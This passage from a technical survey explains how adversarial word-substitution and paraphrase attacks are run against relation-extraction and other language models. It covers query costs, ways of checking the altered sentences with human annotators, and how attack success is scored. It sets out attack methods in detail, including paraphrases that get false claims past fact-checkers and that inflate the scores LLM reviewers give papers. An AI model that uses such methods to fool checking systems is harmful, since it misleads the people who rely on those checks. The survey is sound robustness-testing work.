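An altered sentence passes if its similarity score is above a threshold between 0 and 1. In the attacks on R-BERT, a BERT-based extractor trained on SemEval, the average similarity was 0.67, so the threshold can't have been higher than that. Yoo and colleagues required 0.9 on a related scale.

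### Queries missing from the counts

The TF-IDF method avoids calling the classifier only during the lookup, although Haq and colleagues describe it as never calling the classifier. They build each document from test sentences that all the target models had labelled correctly, so they need the correct labels and each model's earlier outputs. Getting those outputs takes one call per test sentence for each model. For three models, that is 8,151 calls on SemEval, which has 2,717 test sentences, and 46,527 on TACRED.

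An organisation that has just measured its extractor's clean accuracy needs no extra calls to the model, because it already has the labels and outputs and can reuse them for any number of attacks. An outsider with only a commercial interface would have to find labelled sentences and pay for the calls. Taking the lists from labelled training data would avoid the calls, but the lists would then include words from sentences that the model gets wrong.

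The lookup also doesn't account for the queries needed to choose the edits. To find which of five misspellings lowers the model's confidence most, the attack has to query the model with all five. The attacks on SemEval changed between 9% and 14% of the words on average, or about two or three words in a 19-word sentence. Character edits alone would therefore take roughly 10 to 15 queries per sentence, even if ranking required none.

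The counts for the deletion method are harder to explain. For 500 SemEval sentences, Haq and colleagues report between 1,215 and 1,487 calls to find the important words, depending on the model, which is two or three calls per sentence. But an average SemEval sentence has about 17 words outside the mentions, so deleting each in turn should take around 8,500 calls. For 1,000 TACRED sentences, they report 2,571 to 3,019 calls, where about 33,000 should be needed. Skipping function words would reduce the expected totals, but not to two or three calls per sentence.

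The reported times also suggest that the counts are too low. Generating an adversarial sentence with character edits against a convolutional network took 24.7 seconds with deletion and 2.5 seconds with TF-IDF. If deletion had added only 2.4 calls, each call would have taken about nine seconds, which is implausibly slow for such a small network.

The figures are probably counts of the important words found, not of the calls made to find them. Haq and colleagues mention an average of three important words per sentence, but elsewhere say the deletion method calls the classifier for every word. They also list 1,201 to 1,349 calls for finding important words with particle swarm search, which doesn't rank words. Their combined method had counts about 70% lower than deletion alone. The combined method probably does save queries, but the published totals are too unreliable to use in planning a test.

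Query counts leave out some of what other attacks require. *RL-ATTACK* (November 2026) trains an attacking program by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. It counts the calls made for each adversarial example but not those made during training, on the grounds that training uses cheap offline models. PWWS, a synonym attack, originally also swapped named entities. The version in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, omits this swap because it needs the full dataset and the correct labels in advance.

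### Synonyms, thesauruses and swarms

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which also ranks words by the effect of deleting them. When a deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the drop for the old one. In the worked example, deleting "founded" lowers confidence in "founder of" by 0.51. If the deletion also raises "employee of" from 0.05 to 0.44, making it the new label, the word's score is 0.51 + 0.39 = 0.90.

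For each important word, TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of word vectors, all with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.7. It keeps those with the same part of speech and checks the similarity of the whole sentence. If several replacements change the label, it chooses the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original. The published pseudocode compares each new version with the sentence as altered so far, so several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one. The accompanying text describes a comparison with the original sentence, which is what a tester should use. A tester who wants to keep the entity mentions unchanged also has to add a rule for that.

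*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most. It multiplies that drop by the drop from replacing the word with an unknown-word marker, then changes the words with the highest products first. The ranking therefore accounts for how much the available synonyms can lower the model's confidence, but PWWS has to try every synonym of every word before it changes anything.

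WordNet doesn't show which meaning a word has in a particular sentence. For "bank", it lists synonyms for both the financial institution and the side of a river. Jiang and colleagues ran a grammar checker on sentences from several attacks and found an average of 5.2 errors with PWWS on Wiki80, compared with about 0.6 for their own method. PWWS also changed 43% of the words, while their method changed 12%. Limiting the number of words PWWS could change would have improved the grammar but made fewer of its attacks succeed.

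Particle swarm search works on many altered versions of a sentence at once. The version in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) starts with 60 copies of the sentence, each with one random word replaced. In each of up to 20 rounds, the search may replace words in a copy with words from that copy's best version so far and from the best version found among all copies. It also makes random replacements to add variety, and these become less likely as a copy moves away from the original. The search can find combinations of replacements that a greedy search would miss, but it needs many more queries.

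Zang and colleagues take replacement words from HowNet, which describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if they share a part of speech and at least one sense of each is made up of the same units. This method gives more choices than using WordNet, but the shared sense may not be the one used in the sentence.

### Replacements from BERT and from gradients

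A language model can suggest replacement words that fit the surrounding sentence, which a thesaurus ignores. BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), hides a word and has BERT fill the gap, and it can also insert a new word. BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), uses BERT's suggestions in a similar way. The results tend to read smoothly, but a word can suit the context and still express the wrong relation. In "the storm ___ the flood", BERT might suggest "caused", "followed" or "worsened". Zang and colleagues warn that this method can introduce antonyms and merely related words. A relation extractor is right to change its label when that happens.

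Gradient-guided attacks such as HotFlip use the model's gradients to choose both the word to replace and its replacement, so they require white-box access. The gradient shows how the model's error would change if a word's vector moved slightly in any direction. The attack then looks for a real word whose vector lies in the direction that raises the error most. One gradient calculation covers every position in the sentence, which is why these attacks need few queries.

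The gradient does not indicate whether a replacement is a synonym. HotFlip is particularly risky in relation extraction because it often changes prepositions. Jiang and colleagues found that prepositions made up 21.5% of its changes on Wiki80 and 16.6% on TACRED, but were not among the four most frequently changed word types for the other three attacks analysed. Changing "from" to "to" can reverse a relation, and changing "by" can turn the cause into the effect. A tester using such an attack should either block changes to prepositions or check each one by hand.

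### A method based on parts of speech

Jiang and colleagues designed their method for relation classifiers. The program tags each word's part of speech, then goes through the nouns and verbs, and optionally the adjectives and adverbs, in order rather than ranking them by importance. It skips the mentions, other proper nouns and linking verbs such as "is". For each remaining word, it tries WordNet synonyms and narrower terms, adjusted for tense and number so that, for example, a past participle stays a past participle. It stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word.

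The low error rate shows that adjusting the word forms was worthwhile. Using narrower terms is more doubtful because they can add claims that the original sentence did not make, as when "vehicle" becomes "ambulance". The method also misses cases in which the deciding word has no entry in WordNet or belongs to an excluded type. The published pseudocode evidently contains a sign error, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. It keeps a replacement when confidence in the correct label rises, but the worked example in the same paper shows confidence falling.

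### Paraphrases by language models

Single-word edits can't turn "the writer of" into "was written by". A language model can reword the whole sentence, and several recent attacks use the target's reaction to guide the next attempt. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested systems that answer questions from a fixed passage. In one attack, called PAIR, a language model rewords the question and the target answers it. One judging model scores how far the answer departs from the passage, and another decides whether the two questions mean the same. The attack maximises

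R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq),

where S_hall is the score for unfaithful answers, S_eq is 1 for an equivalent question and 0 otherwise, and λ is a large penalty. For relation extraction, the drop in confidence in the correct label could replace S_hall, and the second judge would have to decide whether the relation is the same.

Sharma and colleagues also adapted attacks that replace individual words or word pieces. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. With a small Gemma model and questions about finance, perplexity averaged 1,714 for gradient-guided edits, 535 for synonym swaps and 204 for PAIR's rewordings. The pattern was mostly the same for other models and datasets.

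Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a similar search to raise the scores that language models give to scientific papers. The rewriting model receives its earlier paraphrases and their scores, so it can imitate the ones that worked. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model had up to ten attempts to reword a statement and received the target's confidence after each one. The paraphrase could be up to 20 words longer than the original. That limit is too loose for SemEval, where an average sentence could double in length and add new facts.

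Free paraphrasing can introduce errors. Sharma and colleagues suggested to the rewriting model that it could add ambiguity or subtle hints, and either could change which relation a sentence expresses. A rewriting model may also fail to paraphrase the sentence. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o repeatedly answered a recommended paraphrasing instruction with a line about the date of its training data, until the researchers wrote a more explicit instruction. Software can catch both this kind of reply and a missing entity mention by checking that the two names appear exactly as they did before, but it can't as easily determine whether the sentence still expresses the same relation.

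### When the extractor gives no confidence score

Most of these attacks depend on measuring small drops in the extractor's confidence. A language model used as an extractor may return only the words of a triple, without a confidence score. Deleting a word then usually doesn't change the output, so the ranking formula gives almost every word a score of zero.

Some interfaces report the probability of the generated text. QA-Attack, which Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deceiving question-answering models*, uses this probability to attack systems that answer from a passage. For an answer a, a question q and a passage C, the importance of a word c is

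I(c) = log P(a | q, C) − log P(a | q, C without c).

A tester could replace the answer with the extractor's original triple. QA-Attack also uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network connects each word of the passage to the question. It gets substitute words from BERT.

If the interface doesn't report probabilities, the tester can run the same sentence several times and use the share of runs that return the correct relation. Ten runs give a rough estimate but require ten times as many queries, and the method doesn't help if the model always gives the same output.

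The alternative is an attack that needs only the predicted label. Such attacks usually replace many words until the label changes, then restore as many of the original words as possible without changing it back. *LBA* (2026) describes one designed for small query budgets. In tests on three large language models, it produced better altered texts than three earlier label-only attacks, and on ordinary classifiers its results kept improving as the query budget grew. Those tests used film and business reviews, so its performance on relation extraction is still unknown.

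### Access, cost and faults compared

The query figures below are averages for successful attacks unless marked otherwise in the table. Yoo and colleagues measured those for PWWS and particle swarm search on a BERT classifier of film reviews, using WordNet synonyms for both. These reviews average about 20 words, close to the length of a SemEval sentence. The figures for TextFooler, BAE and the gradient-guided attack come from Li, Hogan and Shang, who attacked an extractor trained on SemEval and allowed changes to the entity mentions.

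| Method | Access needed | Queries per sentence | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haq's combined attack | Confidence scores, labelled sentences and earlier outputs | Published totals unreliable; edits alone need roughly 10 to 15 | Misspellings and false synonyms |
| TextFooler | Confidence scores | 74 | Nearby words that aren't synonyms |
| PWWS | Confidence scores | 71 | Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word |
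| Particle swarm search | Confidence scores | 2,078 | High cost; replacements for the wrong sense |
| BAE | Confidence scores | 75 | Words that fit the sentence but change the relation |
| Gradient-guided attack | The model's gradients | 7 | Unnatural wording |
| Part-of-speech method | Confidence scores | One for each replacement tried | Narrower terms that add information |
| Language-model paraphrase | Confidence scores or a judge's scores | Up to 10 in the 2026 study of deception, plus calls to the rewriting model | Added facts or ambiguity |

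Paraphrase attacks need few queries to the extractor, but this number understates the total compute if the rewriting model is demanding to run, because every attempt also requires a call to that model and often another to a judge. Synonym attacks use almost all their compute on querying the extractor.

Yoo and colleagues also compared search methods while keeping the replacements and constraints the same. On the film reviews, deletion ranking with WordNet synonyms succeeded 54.0% of the time with 40 queries, while changing words in random order succeeded 53.4% of the time with 24. Ranking helped more with HowNet replacements, succeeding 53.6% of the time compared with 48.8% for random order. In relation extraction, a strict limit on changed words should make the order more important, since an attack that may change only three words is more likely to fail if one of the changes has little effect.

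For short texts, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search, which keeps several of the best altered sentences at each step instead of one. Keeping four raised the success rate with WordNet synonyms to 64.6%, using 170 queries on average. Particle swarm search reached 65.4% but used 12 times as many queries.

Beam search with four sentences would therefore suit the synonym part of the hospital's first test, though the limit of 300 queries would cut some longer searches short. Paraphrases need a separate test, because rewording a whole guideline usually changes more than the permitted 20% of its words.

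## Checking the altered sentences and computing the scores

An attack program records a success whenever the extractor's label changes. The change is an error only if the altered sentence still expresses the original relation. If the edit removed the relation, the extractor should have changed its label. The program can't tell these cases apart, so people have to read the altered sentences before anyone computes a score. The question these readers are asked can affect the result as much as the attack does.

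### Two published edits

Haq and colleagues print two examples of successful word-level attacks, and only one is clearly an error by the model. In the doubtful one, a SemEval sentence about a paper and a thesis, "constructed from" became "manufactured against". Most readers would probably find the new wording meaningless, so the right label for the altered sentence is likely "Other". The model's new label, product–producer (82.1% confidence), is also wrong, because part of a thesis doesn't manufacture papers. But the test was meant to show that synonyms can mislead a model, and this error shows a model confidently labelling nonsense. Before counting it as a success, a tester would have to give the altered sentence a new correct label.

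The clear error is on the TACRED sentence about a married couple, in which "wife" became "bride" and "husband" became "hubby". "Bride" alone might leave a reader unsure whether the wedding has taken place, but "hubby" shows that the couple is married. The altered sentence still expresses the spouse relation, so the model was wrong to drop that label.

The second sentence is still clumsy, and few newspapers would print it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, distinguish naturalness from validity. An altered text is valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. Every test needs valid sentences, but they need to be natural only if the claim under test requires it. The hospital's claim does, because pharmacists would not write "hubby" in a prescribing guideline.

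### What the judges in that study did

Haq and colleagues recruited ten graduate students as judges and divided them into two groups of five. They took 100 altered sentences the attack had generated against R-BERT on SemEval and 100 it had generated against SpanBERT on TACRED, and mixed each set with its 100 originals. The judges gave scores from 1 to 5. The description of the task conflates how similar the altered sentence was to the original with how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

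Neither question is about the relation. "Manufactured against" differs from the original by two words, so a judge could reasonably call the sentences similar. Haq and colleagues report that human classification of the altered sentences was close to that of the originals, but they describe no step in which the judges chose a relation from the list. Altered sentences scored only slightly higher than originals for signs of machine editing. This is fair evidence that the edits were hard to notice, but it does little to show that the sentences still expressed the same relations. The share of reported successes that were real errors remains unknown.

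### Four studies of word substitution

Other researchers have checked word-substitution attacks more thoroughly, but on sentiment or news-topic classifiers rather than relation extractors. Four of these studies included TextFooler, which replaces important words with near neighbours. Their results differ greatly, mainly because the researchers asked people different questions.

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
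|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues (2020) | Whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5 | Average of 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues (2021) | Whether each single replacement preserved the meaning, from 1 to 7 | About 4% of successes valid by calculation |
| Mozes and colleagues (2021) | The sentiment of the altered review | 93% of successes kept the original sentiment |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) | The sentiment, and whether a computer had altered the text | 85.9% labelled correctly; 61.5% judged to be altered |

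Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two passages are "similar", because people may say yes to any two sentences that differ by a few words, so they asked directly about meaning. They required an average score of 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One TextFooler edit turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Judges shown real and altered sentences from film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

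They then made TextFooler stricter. Each replacement had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, the whole sentence had to reach 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4. The success rate, which had been between 85% and 95% on five datasets, fell to between 5% and 15%. The limit on word similarity caused most of this drop. Removing it raised the success rate on film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

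Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher conclusion about how well four attacks preserve meaning. Crowd workers rated 100 replacements from each attack as bare word pairs and another 100 inside an 11-word stretch of text. With the surrounding text, 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, the level for "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

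Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the changes in a text would be acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

P(valid) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + ...

With q = 0.24, a text with two changed words has about a 6% chance of being valid and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. By this calculation, 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid.

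The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimated share of valid texts is, if anything, too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together than one at a time. However, the estimate could also be too low. Some texts tolerate substitutions better than others, so acceptable replacements probably cluster in those texts, making more of them wholly valid than the formula implies. If the clustering were complete, 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid instead of 4%, which is still a poor result.

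In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 people alter 170 film reviews one word at a time. The participants could see the model's prediction and were told to preserve the meaning. They changed the model's label for 48.8% of the reviews. Separate raters then labelled the sentiment of each altered review. Only 58% of the successful human edits had kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Testers therefore can't assume that edits are valid because a person made them, even with clear instructions. Both percentages are also slightly too high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

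One of TextFooler's edits helps to explain the gap between 93% and 4%. It changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", reversing the phrase's meaning. The raters still gave the review the most negative score, presumably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion obvious. A review shows the writer's opinion in many places, but a sentence in a relation extraction dataset often states the relation only once, in a word or two, and attacks target exactly those words. The figures for sentiment therefore probably overstate how often relations survive an attack. The figures for meaning may understate it, because a sentence can change its meaning and still express the same relation.

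The study by Dyrmishi and colleagues was the largest, with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts. Participants judged 60.33% of altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the originals. They identified the sentiment correctly in 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of originals. Accuracy on altered texts ranged from 55.4% for BAE to 87.5% for a genetic search called IGA. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on validity, so the cap on changed words that many attack studies rely on is a poor safeguard.

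Newer attacks can fail in the same way. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic scores but came last when people checked whether its output preserved the original meaning. Judges found the original meaning in 7% of the samples, a changed meaning in 63% and nonsense in 30%. The attack filled gaps with a language model's suggestions and sometimes deleted words.

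### A procedure for checking relations

These results suggest asking people to do the extractor's job. Suppose an attack has changed the labels of 200 sentences:

1. Divide the annotators into two groups. The first group receives the altered versions of sentences 1 to 100 and the originals of sentences 101 to 200. The second group receives the rest. Nobody sees both versions of a sentence, and the originals serve as unaltered controls.
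2. Shuffle the sentences and mark the two entity mentions. Hide the dataset's label, the extractor's output and any sign of which sentences are altered.
3. Ask each annotator to choose a relation from the full list, with its definitions. Include "no relation" and "can't tell" as options.
4. Have at least two annotators label each sentence independently, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Count an altered sentence as valid if its agreed label matches the agreed label of its original.

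Recent studies of related systems use parts of this design. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators gave their own verdict on 690 altered claims, 30 for each of 23 rewriting techniques. The researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the correct verdict in more than 80% of cases. Of the claims written with these techniques, 90% kept their verdict. Reversals were rare, and most of the failures were claims that had become too unclear to judge. Annotators could not have reported this problem on a form without a "can't tell" option. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of models that grade mathematical reasoning, the three annotators did not know which attack had produced an example or how the model had scored it.

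The unaltered controls reveal wrong labels in the dataset. They also show how much of the disagreement on altered sentences comes from the edits, since people make mistakes on the controls too. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants gave the wrong sentiment to 28% of altered texts and 11% of originals.

Even with controls, a forced choice between two labels leaves the validity rate uncertain. Let v be the share of altered texts that are valid, and assume that people label valid texts as accurately as originals. If they never give an invalid text its original label, then v = 71.86 / 88.78, or 81%. If the invalid texts have lost their sentiment altogether, people will guess and be "right" half the time. In that case

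v = (71.86 − 50) / (88.78 − 50) = 56%.

Relation extraction has many labels, which makes lucky guesses rarer, and "can't tell" should remove most of those that remain.

Raw agreement between annotators can look impressive merely because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Say two annotators agree on 85% of sentences. If they use four labels equally often, p_e is 0.25 and kappa is 0.80. If each of them answers "no relation" 80% of the time and uses one other label for the rest, p_e is 0.68 and kappa is only 0.53. Since "no relation" dominates TACRED, a study that reports only raw agreement on it reveals little. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles three or more annotators; it was 0.82 in *EST-PRM*.

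Annotators also need a short test before they start. When Hauser and colleagues ran a trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fitted the sentence. The researchers added a warning and rejected workers who gave strange answers to such pairs. For relation extraction, a suitable test item would change "caused" to "preceded".

### Checking by machine

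Human checking is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang et al., 2026) studies attacks that reword false claims to get them past a fact-checking model. One false claim stated that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010. A language model rewrote the claim with the correct year, 2007, and the fact-checker stopped rejecting it. The usual count would record this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite had made the claim true.

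*AtomEval* breaks each claim into units, each consisting of a subject-relation-object triple and any modifiers, such as dates or negations. A second program checks whether the rewrite still implies every unit of the original. Two experts also judged 400 rewrites, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.84. The method matched the human verdict on 87.5% of these rewrites. Without the division into units, the match fell to 69.5%, mostly because the program accepted too many invalid rewrites.

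The method could work for relation extraction, but it would use one relation extractor to check sentences designed to fool another, and the two may share weaknesses. A sentence that fools both would count as invalid, so the test would miss the errors that are hardest to catch. The experts also judged about one in five of the rewrites that the method accepted to be invalid. The method is better suited to removing obvious failures before people check the rest.

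### The scores and their denominators

Most confusion about attack results comes from dividing by different totals.

| Score | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered sentences labelled correctly | All test sentences |
| Accuracy under attack | Sentences still labelled correctly after the attack | All test sentences |
| Attack success rate | Sentences whose label the attack changed | Sentences attacked, normally those first labelled correctly |
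| Validity rate | Label changes on sentences that kept their relation | Label changes that people checked |
| Validity-aware success rate | Label changes on sentences that kept their relation | The same total as the attack success rate |

The last score comes from Cen and colleagues. Against one fact-checker, an attack that deliberately weakened or removed details of the claim had an ordinary success rate of 78.40% and a validity-aware rate of 0.27%.

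If the attack starts only from correctly labelled sentences, the first three scores are linked:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

An extractor that labels 1,000 of 1,250 test sentences correctly has a clean accuracy of 80%. If an attack changes 900 of those 1,000 labels, the success rate is 90% and the accuracy under attack is 8%. A study that tests only the 1,000 correct sentences would report an accuracy under attack of 10% for the same extractor and attack.

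Haq and colleagues' figures for R-BERT don't fit this equation. Character edits lowered its accuracy from 87.7% to 22.5%, which implies a success rate of 74%. Elsewhere they report a success rate of 92.7% for the same kind of attack, which would have lowered accuracy to about 6%. They must have used different definitions or different sets of sentences for the two results.

For a question answering system, a single total also doesn't show how the labels changed. Testers should separately count relations that were lost, invented or changed to another relation. They can't measure invented relations if the attack starts only from sentences that state a relation.

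### A worked example

Take 1,000 sentences that an extractor first labels correctly. An attack changes 900 of the labels, and annotators find that 60% of the 900 altered sentences, or 540, still express the original relation. The other 360 successes are invalid. There are at least three ways to treat them:

- Counting them as errors gives an accuracy under attack of 100 / 1,000, or 10%. This is the figure that most studies report.
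- Counting them as survivals gives (100 + 360) / 1,000, or 46%. The validity-aware success rate is then 54%.
- Discarding them gives 100 / 640, or 16%.

The first method counts 360 label changes as errors, although the extractor may have been correct to make them. The second method counts the extractor as correct on all 360 sentences, which may be too generous. The attack stopped at its first success on each sentence, and some of the changes it never tried might have preserved the relation and still changed the label. With a perfect validity check, the accuracy under this attack would therefore be between 10% and 46%. Discarding the 360 sentences gives 16%, but this is likely to be too low because it assumes that they resemble the other 640. They probably don't, since the attack found no valid success for them on its first attempt.

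The tester can narrow the range by blocking the rejected versions and running the attack again on the 360 sentences. Suppose the attack changes 200 labels this time and annotators accept 90 of the new versions. The attack has now failed on 100 + 160 = 260 sentences and has 630 valid successes, with 110 sentences undecided, so the accuracy is between 26% and 37%. Further rounds would narrow the range again but would require more queries and more reading.

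The experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that the result will often be nearer the top of the range, since few of TextFooler's attacks still succeeded once the search had to respect strict limits. But strict automatic limits also block good edits. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some replacements well below the 0.9 threshold. A different attack might also succeed on the 100 sentences that withstood this one, so the worst-case accuracy could be lower than any of these figures.

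### Potency and resilience

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed two scores that take account of invalid examples, one for attacks and one for systems. Fact verification systems decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Let f(s, a) be the score of system s, from 0 to 1, on the examples that attack a generates. Let c_a be the share of those examples that are correct, meaning that they are grammatical, carry the right label and meet the requirements of the task. For a set of n systems,

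Potency(a) = c_a × (1/n) × Σ_s [1 − f(s, a)]

Resilience(s) = Σ_a [c_a × f(s, a)] / Σ_a c_a.

Potency is the average error that an attack causes, multiplied by the share of its examples that are correct. Resilience is a system's average score across attacks, with more weight for attacks that produce more correct examples.

Thorne and colleagues estimated c_a by having people annotate about 100 examples from each attack without knowing their source. Multiplying each attack's error rate by c_a to get its potency changed the ranking. An attack that paraphrased claims with WordNet synonyms caused the most errors, 65.6%, but only 34% of its examples were correct, so its potency was 22.3%. Handwritten rules, such as turning "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X", caused slightly fewer errors, 63.2%, but 89.5% of their examples were correct, so their potency was 56.5%. Unaltered test claims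 had a potency of 43.5%, higher than the paraphrasing attack's, because the systems already made many mistakes.

The system with the best score in the original competition, 64.0%, had a resilience of 51.1%. The fourth-placed system, which scored 57.0%, had a resilience of 58.7%.

Thorne and colleagues intended the scores to count only correct examples, but the formulas do so only approximately. They multiply by the overall proportion of correct examples instead of removing the incorrect ones individually. That works if systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect examples, which is unlikely, since a sensible answer to a mislabelled example will look like a failure. Suppose 60% of 1,000 examples are correct and a system fails on 600 of the 1,000. The potency is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But anywhere from none to 400 of the failures could be on incorrect examples, so the system could have failed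 on correct examples in anywhere from 20% to 60% of the 1,000 cases.

Resilience also can't correct the result of a single attack, because c_a appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. In the worked example, the resilience would be (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.6 = 10%, the same as the uncorrected accuracy under attack. The score is useful for combining several attacks of different quality. A tester who has checked the successful sentences individually should report the validity-aware success rate.

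### Sampling error

A score from a random sample of sentences is an estimate. For a share p measured on n sentences, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Measured accuracy | Likely range with 100 sentences | Likely range with 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% to 16% | 8% to 12% |
| 46% | 36% to 56% | 43% to 49% |

Using ten times as many sentences cuts the margin to about a third. The approximation becomes unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

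The margin of error often depends more on the number of sentences checked than on the number attacked. If annotators in the worked example read only 100 of the 900 successes and accept 60, the validity rate is 60%, with a margin of nearly 10 points. The upper estimate of 46% then has a margin of about 9 points, even though the attack ran on 1,000 sentences. The persuasion study had only 30 claims for each technique, which gives a margin of 14 points around its 80% cut-off, so some techniques probably landed above or below it by chance.

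The formula also assumes that the sentences are independent. In TACRED's test set, one company is the subject of 270 examples. An extractor's difficulty with a single name can therefore affect many sentences, so the real margin is wider.

To compare two attacks, a tester should run them on the same sentences. With separate samples of 1,000 sentences and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. When the attacks share sentences, only those where exactly one attack succeeds affect the difference. If the first attack alone succeeds on 60 of 1,000 sentences and the second alone on 30, the gap is again 3 points, but the margin of error is only about 1.9 points.

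### When two success rates are comparable

A large sample does not fix a comparison between rates that measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that it make sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately. Their analogy for failing the first condition is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They write about attacks on chatbots, but the conditions apply equally to relation extractors.

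The number of tries is the commonest source of trouble. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries for each goal and the other had one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

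When a language model is used as the extractor, its output can vary from call to call, so an attack that makes many attempts can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose a model returns the wrong relation for an unaltered sentence 5% of the time. Ten calls with that sentence will produce at least one error about 40% of the time. A paraphrase attack that makes ten attempts per sentence and succeeds on 45% of sentences is therefore only slightly better than repeating the original. The proper baseline is the unaltered sentence, sent as many times as the attack queries the model. It also helps to run each successful altered sentence several more times to see whether the error persists.

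A tester comparing attacks should also give them all the same query limit or report their success rates at several limits. An attack allowed 2,000 queries per sentence should beat one allowed 70, even if its method is no better. *LBA* compares five attacks on sentiment classifiers under the same low query limit, then has ten volunteers label the sentiment of 50 altered texts from each attack on each of two datasets to check that the texts are valid. The attacks must also obey the same constraints, as the comparison of TextFooler with GeneticAttack showed.

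The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can bias a comparison too. A fixed list of labels needs no judge beyond a simple match. But when a language model writes relations as free text, something has to decide whether "wed to" counts as "spouse". Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

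TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. In relation extraction, a judge that accepts only exact wording would produce this kind of bias by counting harmless rephrasings as errors. A model that varies its wording would then look more fragile than one that doesn't.

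If people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system separately, the tester can correct the rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the second system, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 fit the example, and the correction gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. The judge's overall accuracy alone is not enough to make this correction.

Success rates for direct and transferred attacks also measure different things. A direct attack searches for weaknesses in the extractor under test. A transferred attack reuses sentences that fooled another model, without adapting them, so its success rate is more a measure of the weaknesses the two models share. If one extractor faces a direct attack and another faces a transferred attack, the second will usually look more robust than it is. The same happens when both are tested on a fixed set of altered sentences that an attacker developed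 against the first.

The starting sentences can also differ between models. In the study by Cen and colleagues, one fact-checker correctly labelled 375 of 400 false claims before the attack and the other 331, so the attack success rates were calculated on different, though overlapping, sets of claims. Haq and colleagues avoided this by attacking only sentences that all their models had labelled correctly. That selection favoured easy sentences, so the results may not hold for those that only the best model got right.

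## What attacks have found in relation extraction models, and how far retraining helps

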